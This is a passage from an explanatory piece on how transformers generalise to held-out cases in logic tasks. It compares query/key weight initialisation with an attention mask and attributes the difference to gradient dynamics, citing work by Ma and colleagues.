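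Logic tasks are a sharper test of this, because two rules can fit all the training cases and disagree on the rest. In the equality test described earlier, the inputs x and y are each 1 or −1, the target is their product, and the training data leave out the case (−1, −1). On the other three cases, xy equals x + y − 1, so the network can learn either rule. For (−1, −1), the product rule gives 1 and the sum rule gives −3. Transformers learn the simpler sum rule, even when their query and key weights are initialised with structure.

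Results varied more on a harder task with 15 overlapping three-way products. Ordinary transformers got 4 percent of the unseen cases right. One way of setting the query and key weights raised this to 59 percent on average, but with a standard deviation of 41 points over five seeds, so it probably worked in some runs and failed in others. Encoding the same pattern another way gave 0.2 percent. The mask gave 99 percent with almost no variation.

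Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradients. Query and key weights also process the content of the input, so fitting the data changes them and, as a side effect, the pattern. Each entry of the mask affects only one connection, and its gradient contains a factor that shrinks as the entry grows. For an entry of 4, which leaves a connection almost fully open, that factor is about 0.02. Training can still change the mask, but changes the strongest parts of the pattern slowly.
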